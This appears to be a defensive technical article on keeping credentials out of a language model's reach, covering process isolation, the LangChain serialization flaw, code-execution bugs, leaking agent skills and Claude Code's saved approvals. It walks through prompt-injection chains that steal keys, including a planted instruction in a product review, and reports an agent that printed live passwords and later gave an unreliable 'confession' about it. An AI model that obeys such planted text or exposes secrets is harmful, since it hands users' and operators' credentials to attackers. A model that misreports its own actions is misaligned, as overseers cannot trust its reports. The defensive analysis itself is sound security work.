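# Keeping system secrets from a language model that runs beside them: process isolation and credential separation

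## How a secret in a running program can reach a language model

A secret is any value whose disclosure does harm, and a credential is a secret that proves the right to use a service. Process isolation means running parts of a computer system as separate programs, or on separate machines, so that one part cannot read another's memory and files. Credential separation means keeping passwords, API keys and access tokens in a part of the system that a language model, and any code it writes, cannot read. Programmers used both practices long before language models existed. They matter for language models because a program that contains a model also holds secrets for ordinary reasons, and the model can repeat or act on any text it receives, including text written by strangers.

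An imaginary online shop has built a support assistant into its web application. The application passes customers' questions to a language model, which answers them, sometimes after looking up an order or requesting a refund. The application needs a password for the database of customers and orders, and a payment key to charge and refund cards. It had both before the shop added the model, and the shop does not intend the model to see either.

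### Where the two secrets sit

The web application runs as a process, which is a running program with its own memory, environment variables and access rights. The operating system keeps the memory of each process separate, so a bug in the shop's mail program does not ordinarily expose the web application's data. But within a process, every function and every library the developers have installed can read anything in that process's memory.

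Credentials usually get into that memory from a configuration file on disk or from environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. According to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a child process, which is one started by another process, inherits a copy of its parent's environment. This happens automatically, so if the web application starts a small program to resize product photos, that program also receives the payment key. The manual for systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, advises against putting secrets in environment variables at all, because the values pass down the tree of processes, even across security boundaries, and unprivileged programs on the same machine can request them from systemd. It points to separate settings for passing a credential to a service.

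Every process also runs under a user account, and the operating system decides largely by account which files the process may open. A container adds further restrictions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives a group of processes their own view of the file system, the network and other running programs, though they still share that kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so code inside it has far fewer ways to affect the host. Neither protects secrets from the code inside if somebody puts them there too, for example by starting a container with the payment key in its environment.

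### What the model itself can read

A language model cannot inspect the files or memory of the application it runs in. It computes on its context, the text it is working from at one step (instructions, conversation, results of earlier actions), and produces more text. It has no operation for opening a file or reading a memory address. This holds even if the shop runs the model itself and the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are in the same process as the payment key. The calculation takes the context as input and does not read the memory where the key is stored.

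The software around the assistant is what lets it act. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results, and the harness is the ordinary software that runs the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." A refund works roughly as follows. The application sends the model the conversation, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a structured request for the refund tool, giving an order number and an amount. The application's own code carries out the refund, then sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's reply and the result. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer.

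The model receives a function's description and result, but never its code. The refund function can therefore use the payment key without the key entering the model's context.

### Three routes from the process to the model

The most direct route is for the host program to put the secret into the prompt. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, from Auth0, a company that sells login and identity software, shows how easily a developer can make this mistake. In its example, a developer writes an assistant that sends push notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer lists the key among the tool's required arguments. The model then has to supply that argument, so the developer writes the key into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The key stays in the context for the whole session. Auth0 describes the same mistake in skill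 files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, with an access token for the chat service Slack written into the text.

In the shop, the equivalent is a refund tool that takes the payment key as an argument. The fix is to remove that argument and have the refund function fetch the key itself after the model has specified the order and the amount. Two other popular fixes are much weaker. One is to tell the model never to reveal the key, which fails as a boundary because the model may not follow the instruction. The other is an "ignore file" that lists files a coding agent should not open. Auth0 acknowledges that this keeps the agent from reading a key file on its own initiative, but it has no effect on text that the application inserts into the prompt.

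A tool can also return the secret, even without an attacker. A file-reading tool may open a configuration file to find one setting and return the secret along with it. A search of the customer database may return a note into which an employee once pasted a password. A failed connection may produce an error message that contains the full connection string, including the password. Agent frameworks also commonly feed the printed output of scripts into the context, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*.

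The remaining route is code that the model wrote. Suppose the shop gives the assistant a tool that runs short Python programs, so that it can work out delivery times. The harness runs the code in a child process that inherits the web application's environment, so the code can read both credentials. It can return them, which puts them in the model's context, or send them over the network without the model ever receiving them. Coding agents routinely run code this way. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* that every command OpenAI's Codex CLI executes runs as a subprocess that inherits variables from the developer's shell, and that those variables routinely include cloud credentials and database connection strings. Codex has a setting that restricts what the subprocess receives, but Vaughan thinks most developers leave it at the default without knowing what the default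 does.

The access control literature calls the underlying condition ambient authority, which means that a program can use a right because of where it runs and under whose account, even though no one specifically granted it that right. Chen and colleagues apply the term to agent skills, many of which run directly on the user's machine and so can access its environment variables, configuration files and network connection. Ordinary desktop programs have the same authority, and people have accepted that for decades. But people wrote those programs in advance, and others could inspect them. The assistant may have written its code only thirty seconds ago, and a customer's message may have influenced it.

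Auth0 recommends environment variables as one proper place for keys and holds that secrets can safely exist in the same process as the agent, provided they stay out of the context. This advice is right for the refund tool, but it assumes that the model can affect things only through the application's own fixed code. That assumption fails when a tool runs model-written code with the application's rights. In that case, the systemd developers' warning is more relevant than Auth0's advice, even though it has nothing to do with AI.

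Some providers, including Anthropic, offer a code tool that runs on their own machines. A program run there does not descend from the shop's web application, so it does not inherit the application's environment.

### When an outside provider hosts the model

Most applications do not run their own model but send the context over the network to a provider, so the provider also receives any secret in the prompt or in a tool result. Each turn of the loop sends the earlier messages again, so the secret is sent repeatedly. Encrypting the connection protects the secret from eavesdroppers but not from the provider. The shop's payment key is then on another organisation's machines, subject to that organisation's logging and retention rules. If the shop is unhappy with those rules, its remedy is to replace the key. When code written by the model reads a secret, the secret reaches the provider only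 if the harness sends the code's output back.

Running the model locally removes the provider, but some program still has to hold the contexts. In 2026, Ollama, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware, had a flaw that could expose them. A malformed model file could make Ollama's file loader read past the end of the memory set aside for it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the memory beyond that point might contain environment variables, API keys, system prompts and users' conversations. The data ended up in the model file that Ollama was building, and an attacker could then make the server upload that file elsewhere. The Hacker News (2026) traces the fault to a function that bypassed the programming language's memory checks. Red Hat rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10, but noted that Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own machine, so the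 flaw mainly endangered servers whose owners had opened them to the internet.

In the Ollama flaw, the host program leaked the contents of its memory, as other server programs have before it, and the secrets happened to be in the same process. No model read that memory, though the flaw is easy to mistake for a case in which one did.

### How a secret gets out, and what a thief can do with it

Once a secret is in the context, the model may include it in an answer by accident or because someone asked for it. Someone other than the user can make that request through prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs.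 A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. At the shop, the hidden sentence could be in a delivery note or a product review that the assistant looks up.

David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which a database runs text from a web form as though it were a command. Programmers have largely solved the older problem, because a database handles commands and data separately, and a properly written query marks which text is data. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark untrusted text, train models to give it less weight, and try to detect attacks, and David C thinks such measures can make an attack harder. But David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as they can the database attack, and proposes treating the model as "inherently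 confusable", meaning a component with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges can cause it to use.

If that is right, the defence has to come from limiting what the system permits. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. While the shop's assistant reads a customer's message, it should be able to look up only that customer's orders. David C also advises keeping detailed logs, potentially of the model's full input and output, to notice attacks in progress. This is sensible, but if a shop keeps a payment key in its system prompt, logs of the full input will contain the key too.

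The harm a leaked credential can do depends on what else the service requires from whoever presents it, and often it requires nothing else. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Many API keys work the same way. Anyone who copies such a credential can use it from another machine, even after the conversation has ended, until it expires or someone revokes it. The standard therefore requires protecting tokens in storage and in transit, allows short token lifetimes, and discourages putting tokens in web addresses, because servers are very likely to log the addresses.

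A stolen payment key will often work from anywhere. If the shop's database accepts connections only from the shop's own network, however, a stolen database password is of little use to someone outside that network, at least until they find a way in.

### Three degrees of exposure

A model can have three kinds of access to a secret. The secret may be in the context, where the model has its text. It may be within reach, which means the model does not have the text but could fetch it with a tool call. Or it may be usable only, which means the model can cause the system to use the secret but cannot read it. Either of the shop's secrets can fall into any of these categories, depending on how the developers build the assistant.

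| Degree of exposure | Database password | Payment key |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | The system prompt gives the password so that the model can fill in connection details | The refund tool takes the key as an argument |
| Within reach | A file-reading tool can open the configuration file | Model-written code runs in a child process that inherited the key |
| Usable only | A lookup function connects to the database and returns one customer's orders | The refund function adds the key after the model has named the order and amount |

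How exposed a secret is depends on everything the agent can do, so adding one tool can change it. A shop may build its refund function so that the agent can use the payment key but not read it. If the shop adds a Python tool for delivery times six months later, the agent can then obtain the key through that tool, even though the refund function hasn't changed.

It is prudent to treat a secret in the context as disclosed to everyone who can read the conversation, the logs or the provider's copies, and to replace it. The risk is harder to judge when the secret is only within the model's reach. The model may never fetch it, and whether it does depends on its training, its instructions and what an attacker manages to put in front of it. The safest of the three cases is a secret the model can use but not read, though this can still lead to harm. An attacker who injects an instruction cannot steal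 the payment key from a well-built refund function, but may be able to get the model to request refunds. The shop therefore needs a limit in the function itself, such as refunding only to the original card and never more than the customer paid.

### Why a second process under the same account is a weak boundary

Running the model's code in a separate process with a clean environment prevents it from inheriting the payment key. But if both processes run under the same user account, the operating system will often let the model's process read the key from the other process.

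If the program and the model run under the same account, both can open any configuration file that the account may open. Linux also presents the environment variables each process started with as a file. Whether another process may read that file depends on what the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) calls a ptrace access check. Ptrace is the facility that debuggers use to examine a running program. Under the rule in the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the kernel first refuses access unless the user and group IDs of the two processes match or the caller holds a special privilege. It then refuses if the target has marked itself as closed to inspection, and finally applies the checks of any security modules. Two ordinary processes of one account normally pass all these checks. Deleting a variable after startup doesn't help, because the file still shows the original environment.

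The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* calls it a "particularly troubling weakness" that a single user can examine the memory and running state of any of their processes. It gives the example of an attacker who takes over a chat program and uses it to extract credentials from the browser or from a remote login session. Yama is an optional security module that restricts this access. At its default setting, a process without special privileges may attach to another, as a debugger does, only if the other process is its descendant or has explicitly allowed it.

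But Yama's default restricts only the check for attaching, and the file with the starting environment is protected by a weaker check for reading. So a child process of the web application may be unable to attach to its parent but still able to read the payment key from the parent's starting environment. A program can prevent this by marking itself as off limits. The program that holds a user's remote login keys (ssh-agent) does this, but many programs do not, according to the kernel documentation.

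Encrypting the key file fails for a related reason. The web application has to start without a person typing a passphrase, so its account must be able to decrypt the file. An agent that can run programs under that account can run the one that decrypts it. text/plain's *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023), a blog post about software on users' own computers, makes the general argument that a program can undo whatever it does to protect a secret, and so can an attacker in the same position. Its example is malware that runs inside a user's account and reads the browser's encrypted storage with the user's own key. Encryption still helps if someone steals the disk or finds a stray backup. Hiding the file under an unlikely name helps less, since an agent that can list directories or read the application's source code will find it.

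In its deployment guidance for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes a security boundary as something that separates components with different levels of trust. A trust domain is a set of components that can all read the same secrets and use the same rights. The shop's web application and a second process under its account usually form one trust domain. To separate them, the shop has to run the model's code under an account that cannot open the configuration file or inspect the web application, or in a container or virtual machine that starts without either credential. If that code needs to call the payment service, something outside its trust domain, such as a proxy, has to add the key to the request.

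## LangChain: a model library that runs inside the application's process

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Like any library, it is loaded by Python into the application's own process, so it is even closer to the application's secrets than a second process under the same account. It fills in prompt templates, calls the model, carries out the model's tool requests and keeps the conversation history. It also needs the model provider's key, which it usually reads from an environment variable. The shop's database password and payment key are often in the same environment.

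The Hacker News reported more than 52 million downloads of the main LangChain package in one week of March 2026. Automated build systems account for many downloads of any popular package, so the number of users is much smaller. But Tokarev (2026) points out in *LangDrained* that some organisations run LangChain without knowing it, because another library they chose installs it.

### Model-written code in the host process

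In 2023, several of these libraries ran model-written code inside the application's own process. LangChain, for example, offered an agent that answered questions about a spreadsheet. It put the user's question into a template, the model replied with Python code, and LangChain passed the reply to `exec`, a built-in function that runs text as code in the current process. This is worse than the child process in the shop's delivery-time tool, because a child process can be started without the keys in its environment, while `exec` runs the code in the process that already holds them. Anyone who could get the model to write different code could run that code on the server.

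In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how common remote code execution vulnerabilities were. Their tool, LLMSmith, searched the source code of 11 frameworks for paths from a public function to a dangerous one such as `exec`, and they found 20 vulnerabilities. They then attacked 51 applications through their ordinary text boxes and succeeded against 17. They could run code in 16 cases and take full control of the server in 14. Most of the applications kept their OpenAI keys in the server's environment variables, so an attacker could steal them with a one-word command that prints the environment.

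The 17 successes do not show how common the vulnerability is among model applications in general, because the researchers picked 24 of the 51 applications for having source code that called a vulnerable function. Attacks succeeded against 14 of those, compared with 3 of the 27 found by searching app markets. The other 34 applications were not necessarily well defended. Thirteen malfunctioned during the test and ten could not run code at all. Only two were protected by a measure around code execution, which was to run the Python in the user's browser instead of on the server. One framework, PandasAI, had built its own sandbox inside the Python process, with lists of permitted keywords and functions, but the researchers escaped it using ordinary features of the language.

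Since then, LangChain and LlamaIndex, another framework in the study, have warned developers about their code-running functions, and companies have begun to sell separate sandboxes for model-written code, but the mistake has not disappeared. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 known vulnerabilities in open-source AI software and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a model. In 20 of the 41, the software executed code or an expression that the model had generated. Their data cover 2023 to 2025 but are not broken down by year, so they cannot show whether the practice is declining. One of their examples, from 2025, is in Langroid, a framework in which Liu and colleagues had already found the same kind of flaw in a different function.

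Some of these frameworks also have code-execution flaws that attackers can exploit without involving a model. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, September 2026) reported attacks on Langflow, also one of the 11, through a flaw that let strangers run Python on a server without logging in.

### How a saved message could fetch a key

The flaw that LangChain disclosed in December 2025 is subtler because the model did not have to write any code. It concerns serialization, which turns an object in a program's memory into text the program can store or send, and deserialization, which rebuilds the object from that text. A chat application does both when it saves a conversation and later loads it.

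LangChain saves an object as a dictionary, which in Python is a set of named values. It reserves the name "lc" to mark dictionaries that describe its own objects, which distinguishes them from ordinary data. When the loading function finds this name, it builds whatever object the dictionary describes. One kind of marked dictionary represents a secret. It contains only the name of an environment variable, and the loading function replaces the dictionary with that variable's value. This is a sensible feature because it lets a developer save a configured connection to a model without writing the API key to disk.

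But ordinary data can also contain a value named "lc". The saving functions should have escaped such data, which means changing it slightly so that the loading function would still treat it as data, but they did not. The flaw had existed for two and a half years when Cyata (2025), the security company that reported it, found it. Cyata had already been auditing the loading side for some time, and remarks that missing code is harder to notice than bad code.

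To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get a dictionary of the right shape into data that the application would save and reload. A model's reply could contain one, because replies in LangChain have fields for extra arguments and metadata as well as text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a vulnerability database entry that carries LangChain's own advisory, names these fields as the most common route, because prompt injection can influence their contents.

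An attack on the shop might start with a customer hiding an instruction in a product review that the assistant looks up. The model follows the instruction and returns a reply whose extra fields contain a dictionary marked as a secret, with the name of the environment variable that holds the payment key. LangChain saves the reply while streaming it or recording the conversation. When LangChain reloads the reply, it finds the mark, reads the key from the environment and replaces the dictionary with it. This can happen even if the shop's developers never call a loading function themselves, because several of the twelve exposed uses listed in the advisory, including conversation history and an older way of streaming events, save and reload data internally.

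Once the key is in the application's data, the model may repeat it in an answer if the application puts the reloaded history into the model's context. Cyata also found a way for an attacker to get the key without seeing any answer. The loading function would build only classes on an approved list, and most of those do little when created, but a class for connecting to Amazon's model service made a network request immediately. An attacker could use the saved data to set the address of that request and include the value of any environment variable in it. The key could therefore leave the server without ever entering the model's context. Cyata also looked for a way to run arbitrary code, but the only one it found depended on the application later using a rebuilt template.

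The developers had limited the payment key to the "usable only" degree of exposure. The flaw put it "within reach", even in an application with no tool for reading files or running code.

### What the fix changed

The flaw affected langchain-core, which contains LangChain's basic parts. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the official record, lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions, so earlier releases in both the 0.x and 1.x lines were vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a matching flaw in the JavaScript edition of LangChain. The advisory rates the Python flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged Cyata's report within a day and published the fix about three weeks later.

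The fix adds the missing escape and makes the loading function stricter by default, which breaks some existing applications. The function now builds only classes from the core package unless the developer names others, and it refuses a type of template that can execute code. The `secrets_from_env` setting, which lets the function read secrets from the environment, is now off by default. This last change matters most for the shop's keys, because even if an attacker finds a new way past the escaping, a dictionary marked as a secret won't yield a value from the environment unless a developer has turned the setting back on.

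The variable itself stays in the environment, where all the other code in the process can still read it.

### Whether a patch is enough

All software has bugs, and LangChain fixed this one quickly. Installing the update takes much less work than redesigning an application, so anyone still running an old version should update first. But LangChain's record in the months around the bug suggests that it was not the main problem.

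OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* describes an earlier flaw in LangChain's prompt templates. Someone who could supply a template could use it to move from object to object in the program's memory until they reached something sensitive. In March 2026 Tokarev published a flaw in the function that loads prompt settings from a file. These settings can refer to other files, and LangChain opened any path they gave. It accepted only a few file types, but these included JSON and YAML, which many tools use to store credentials. Tokarev had reported the flaw in December, but the December update did not fix it, so an application that loaded prompt settings written by outsiders stayed exposed until late March, however promptly its owners had updated. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Anthropic package* (2026) lists a related problem in a file-search tool for agents, which checked the folder where a search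 began but not whether the matching files were inside it.

The flaw most similar to December's came in May 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), some older parts of LangChain still called the loading function with its widest list of approved classes, and a second error let crafted data avoid the new escaping. The advisory mentions possible disclosure of credentials, because some classes may read credentials from the environment when a program creates an instance. December's safer default would not prevent that, since such a class looks up its own key. LangChain fixed the errors in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 and began to retire the older functions.

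These flaws did not all threaten the same applications. The May flaw required an application to accept structured data from outsiders and pass it on with its structure intact. An application that reduces every incoming message to plain text was unlikely to be exposed, and the shop could do this with almost no effort. Still, a developer who installed every update on its release day would have fixed each flaw only after someone had found it, and the same keys would have been in the process each time.

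Updating also carries a risk. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM, another popular library for calling models, published a release containing a credential stealer. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* explains that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the application never imported LiteLLM, and took cloud credentials as well as the provider keys that LiteLLM stores. The attack did not involve prompt injection or a mistake by a model. A team that installed new releases immediately would have been worse off that day than one that waited a week.

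A shop can limit in advance how much the next flaw will expose. It could keep LangChain but run the assistant as a separate service, under its own account and with only the model provider's key, and have that service request refunds from the web application. A flaw in LangChain would then expose a key that the shop can replace and put a spending limit on. The library could not read the payment key, although a hijacked assistant could still request refunds.

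### When a library in the same process is good enough

Developers have good reasons to put everything in one process. Calling a function in the same program takes far less time than sending a request to another one, and the developer has only one program to deploy and can trace errors more easily. Isolation also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that conventional sandboxes are large and that strict limits can break a framework's features. They found that Auto-GPT, an early agent, lost a good deal of efficiency by starting a separate container each time it ran code. Running Python in the browser was safe, but it was slow to load and supported only some of the libraries that model-written code tends to need. Hosted sandboxes have since made isolation easier to set up, though they add a supplier and a network connection.

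Running the library inside the application's process is defensible for some jobs. Suppose the shop runs a program each night that has a model turn the staff's product notes into catalogue descriptions. The model reads only text that employees wrote, it has no tools, and the program treats its reply as plain text. No outsider can shape the model's output, so an attacker could not have used the December flaw, and a second process would add work for little benefit.

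Trusted text is the more important of the two conditions and the easier to lose. The December flaw did not require the model to have any tools, so the customer assistant would have been vulnerable even without them. The nightly job would stop meeting the trusted-text condition if somebody added customer reviews to the product notes to make the descriptions livelier, a change people are unlikely to see as a security decision. Neither condition protects against a malicious release like LiteLLM's. The nightly job should run without the payment key in any case, since writing catalogue descriptions doesn't require charging cards.

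## Agent skills that print credentials, and the copies that remain

A script that logs in to a service needs a credential, and it also has to return a result to the agent that started it. If it prints the credential along with the result, the model receives the credential, however well the operating system isolates the script's process. Chen and colleagues examined a large sample of agent skills and found that this was by far the most common careless leak.

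A skill is a folder containing instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md, that an agent follows for one kind of job, such as managing a calendar or packaging an app. It may also contain scripts, which the harness runs when the model follows the instructions and requests them. People share skills through public code repositories and marketplaces, generally without a systematic check on how the skills handle credentials.

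### How the researchers looked for leaks

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 listed on the open marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. They used a sample because they wanted to run the suspicious skills and could not do that for the whole marketplace. They counted a leak only if a credential reached a recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed, so a weather skill that sends its key to the weather service does not count.

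The researchers first ran a keyword search for words such as "token", the fixed prefixes of well-known kinds of key, and code that reads environment variables. They set aside the 8,343 skills with no matches, then checked the context of each match in the rest. In the instructions, they kept a match if a word like "password" appeared within three sentences of a verb like "send" or "log", or if the wording resembled prompt injection or an attempt to trick someone into handing over a key. In the code, they kept a match if a credential was passed to a function that prints, writes a file or sends data over the network. This left 3,156 skills.

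The researchers ran each of these in a container with Claude Code and planted fake credentials where the skill would expect real ones. Each fake carried a marker unique to that skill so that they could trace it. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task, then three more times with an injected instruction, such as one to output the API key, in the material it processed. The 1,427 skills that exposed a credential in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run went on to the last stage.

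Three of the researchers then compared each skill's documentation with its behaviour. They cleared 907 skills that had sent credentials only to documented destinations. They judged that another 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and that 83 were malicious, for a total of 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample.

| When the skill exposed a credential | Careless | Malicious | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
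| In at least two of three ordinary runs, but no attacked run | 181 | 11 | 907 |
| In at least two ordinary runs and at least one attacked run | 19 | 72 | 0 |
| In at least one attacked run and at most one ordinary run | 237 | 0 | 0 |

### From a debug line to the model's context

The usual leak begins when a developer writing a skill adds a line that prints the token to check whether the login works. This old habit is nearly harmless on the developer's own computer, but the developer then publishes the skill with the line still in it.

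Later, somebody else's agent runs the script. The harness captures everything the script prints, including the token, and adds it to the context because the model uses the output to check whether the script worked. Anyone who can question the agent can then ask for the token.

One skill in the study, google-workspace, connects an agent to Google's office services through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. The skill's script printed both the access token, which accompanies each request, and the refresh token, which lets a program get a new access token when the old one expires. According to Chen and colleagues, a request as simple as "show me the tokens in the output" would be enough to extract them. They confirmed the leak in their sandbox with an instruction hidden in material that the skill read.

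The damage depends on who can put text in front of the agent. If only the owner of the Google account talks to it, the owner gains nothing new by asking for the tokens, and the danger comes from injected instructions and from copies in logs or at the model's provider. The risk would be greater if the imaginary shop gave this skill to its support assistant to look up delivery slots in a calendar. Any customer could then ask for the tokens, and the refresh token might work for months. The study doesn't separate these two situations, and since many skills run on one person's own machine, its count of leaks includes many of the less serious kind.

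The 437 careless skills contained 1,371 issues. Of these, 1,007 (73.5%) were what the researchers call information exposure, which covers console logs, debugging output and responses from services. The malicious skills had another 337 issues, so information exposure makes up about 59% of all 1,708.

The next most common mistake, which Chen and colleagues found in 107 skills, was to write a credential directly into the skill's files. Such a credential usually belongs to the skill's author, and everyone who downloads the skill gets a copy. One author had encoded the secret in Base64, which anyone can easily decode. Another 77 skills passed credentials in places such as command-line arguments, which other programs on the same machine can often see. Five left credentials behind in files. One of these, a skill for packaging Mac apps, wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every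 account on the machine can usually read.

About 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials had commit messages that mentioned an AI coding tool. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. That is plausible, but they give no comparable figure for skills without hardcoded credentials, and people who write skills for AI agents presumably use AI tools heavily anyway.

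The malicious skills could steal credentials without anyone asking the model a question. One offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Another hid its theft code in its logo, using an image format that can contain scripts. In 397 of the 520 leaking skills, the researchers needed both the instructions and the code to identify the leak, so a marketplace that scans only code would miss many of them.

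### How far the figures can be trusted

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6%, leaked credentials through a channel that was open "during normal execution". Their test results do not support that wording, because only 283 skills leaked repeatedly in ordinary use. The other 237, in the last row of the table, leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs, and it took an injected instruction to expose them. They are still unsafe for an agent that reads web pages or strangers' messages, but someone who uses one on trusted material may never see a leak.

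The other 54 skills had credentials in their source code but did not leak them when they ran. It is unclear how they passed a procedure that kept only skills with suspicious runtime behaviour. In the sandbox, "exploitable" means that a fake credential appeared where it should not have, and the researchers did not use it to break into anything.

The 3.1% is a share of listed skills. A skill with thousands of users counts the same as one that nobody installed, so the figure does not give a user's chance of installing one that leaks credentials. It covers a single marketplace and a single agent. It may also be too low, because the code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript properly and lost track of a credential once the code copied it into another variable. Each run ended after two minutes, so it could have missed slower behaviour.

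None of this casts much doubt on the main mechanism, because any harness that passes printed output to the model will also pass it any token a skill prints, whichever marketplace the skill came from.

### Approved commands with passwords in them

When a conversation ends, a printed token is lost with the context unless something has saved it. Coding agents save many records, and in November 2026 the security company Apiiro showed how one such record had become public.

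Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Some rules are general patterns, such as permission to run any test, but often the rule is the full text of the command.

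Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, describes a typical case. A developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password from the project's configuration, and the developer permanently approves the command. The password is already in the context, since the model wrote it into the command. The approval also saves it to a text file, where it stays after the conversation ends.

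The file is meant to stay on the developer's computer, so Claude Code adds it to the developer's global ignore list for Git, the program most developers use to record and share versions of their code. But that list is not shared with the project. toolpotion (2026), in *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo*, points out that it gives no protection on a new machine or to a file committed before the entry was added. A security professional writing for ironPeak describes finding the file in their own repository, containing database passwords and API keys, after approving commands with half a second's thought each.

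Press reports of Apiiro's findings give different totals. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file on GitHub. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026), 1,122 of those copies contained a total of 1,379 secrets. Apiiro then found another 1,160 secrets in older versions of projects, in a settings file that teams share, and in saved conversations with agents. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives the combined total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets instead of the number of files containing them.

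About 1% of the public copies contained a secret. The risk rises with use because approvals accumulate. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest. According to toolpotion, more than a third of the files with secrets contained a way into a database. Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so some may have expired or belonged to test systems.

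Months earlier, in April 2026, the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and found the same file in 428 of them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of the files contained live credentials. That is about one in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro found on GitHub, though from far fewer files.

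### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team responded to the findings in an online discussion. According to TechSpot, he said that the team was looking into prevention, that developers should almost never commit these files, and that the cases arose when "the files were manually created and checked in". However, Apiiro reports that Claude Code often commits changes to the file without the user doing anything.

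Both accounts could be true. Git ignores a listed file only until someone commits it manually. After that, an agent that commits all of a project's changes will also commit each newly approved command. Neither side has published figures on how often this happens.

Cherny also recommended Claude Code's auto mode, which uses classifiers to decide on routine requests so users have fewer rules to maintain. Another participant replied that auto mode can still save sensitive commands. Cherny called this a good catch and said the team was considering a built-in scanner for secrets.

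A user had described the problem in Claude Code's public bug tracker in August 2025, more than a year earlier. That report and several later ones closed automatically after 60 days without activity. Cornelißen adds that Apiiro looked at 16 coding agents, found that only Claude Code stored the full command by default, and reproduced the problem with recent Claude models. The fault is therefore in the harness, and a more careful model would only partly make up for it.

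Developers can avoid the problem by keeping passwords out of commands. Most database programs can read the password from a separate file or an environment variable, so the approved command doesn't need to contain it. The agent could still access the password, but the password would no longer be in the list of commands that grows with each approval.

### When a configuration file is missing

An agent can also print secrets without a carelessly written skill or an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read out all the environment variables on the machine, including live passwords.

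Listing the environment variables is a reasonable thing for a programmer to try, because a setting missing from the expected file may well be there, and one short command prints them all. A human who ran that command would probably forget the passwords, but when an agent runs it, the harness puts the whole list into the context, just as it does with the output of a skill's debug line.

The assistant's "confession" is weak evidence of what happened, because a model can produce a fluent but false account of its own behaviour. A log of the commands it ran would be better evidence. The story also appears to come from NordLayer, a company that sells network security. But an agent could behave this way under ordinary conditions, and a developer can prevent the worst of it by starting the agent with only the environment variables it needs.

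It is hard to establish how often AI tools cause leaks. The best-known numbers come from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, GitGuardian's 2026 report found about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The report also found that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole.

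Docker takes this to mean that code written with an agent leaks twice as often as code written without one, but the comparison is looser than that and does not establish that the AI caused the difference. People may use AI more for new projects that connect to many outside services, and such projects have more keys to leak. The doubling is still a reason to check AI-assisted code carefully.

### What redaction catches

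Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses redact recognised credential patterns from printed output before it enters the context. Redaction works well for credentials with a distinctive form, such as Amazon's access keys, which begin with "AKIA", and many GitHub tokens, which begin with "ghp_". A filter can replace these strings with a placeholder, usually without removing anything the model needs.

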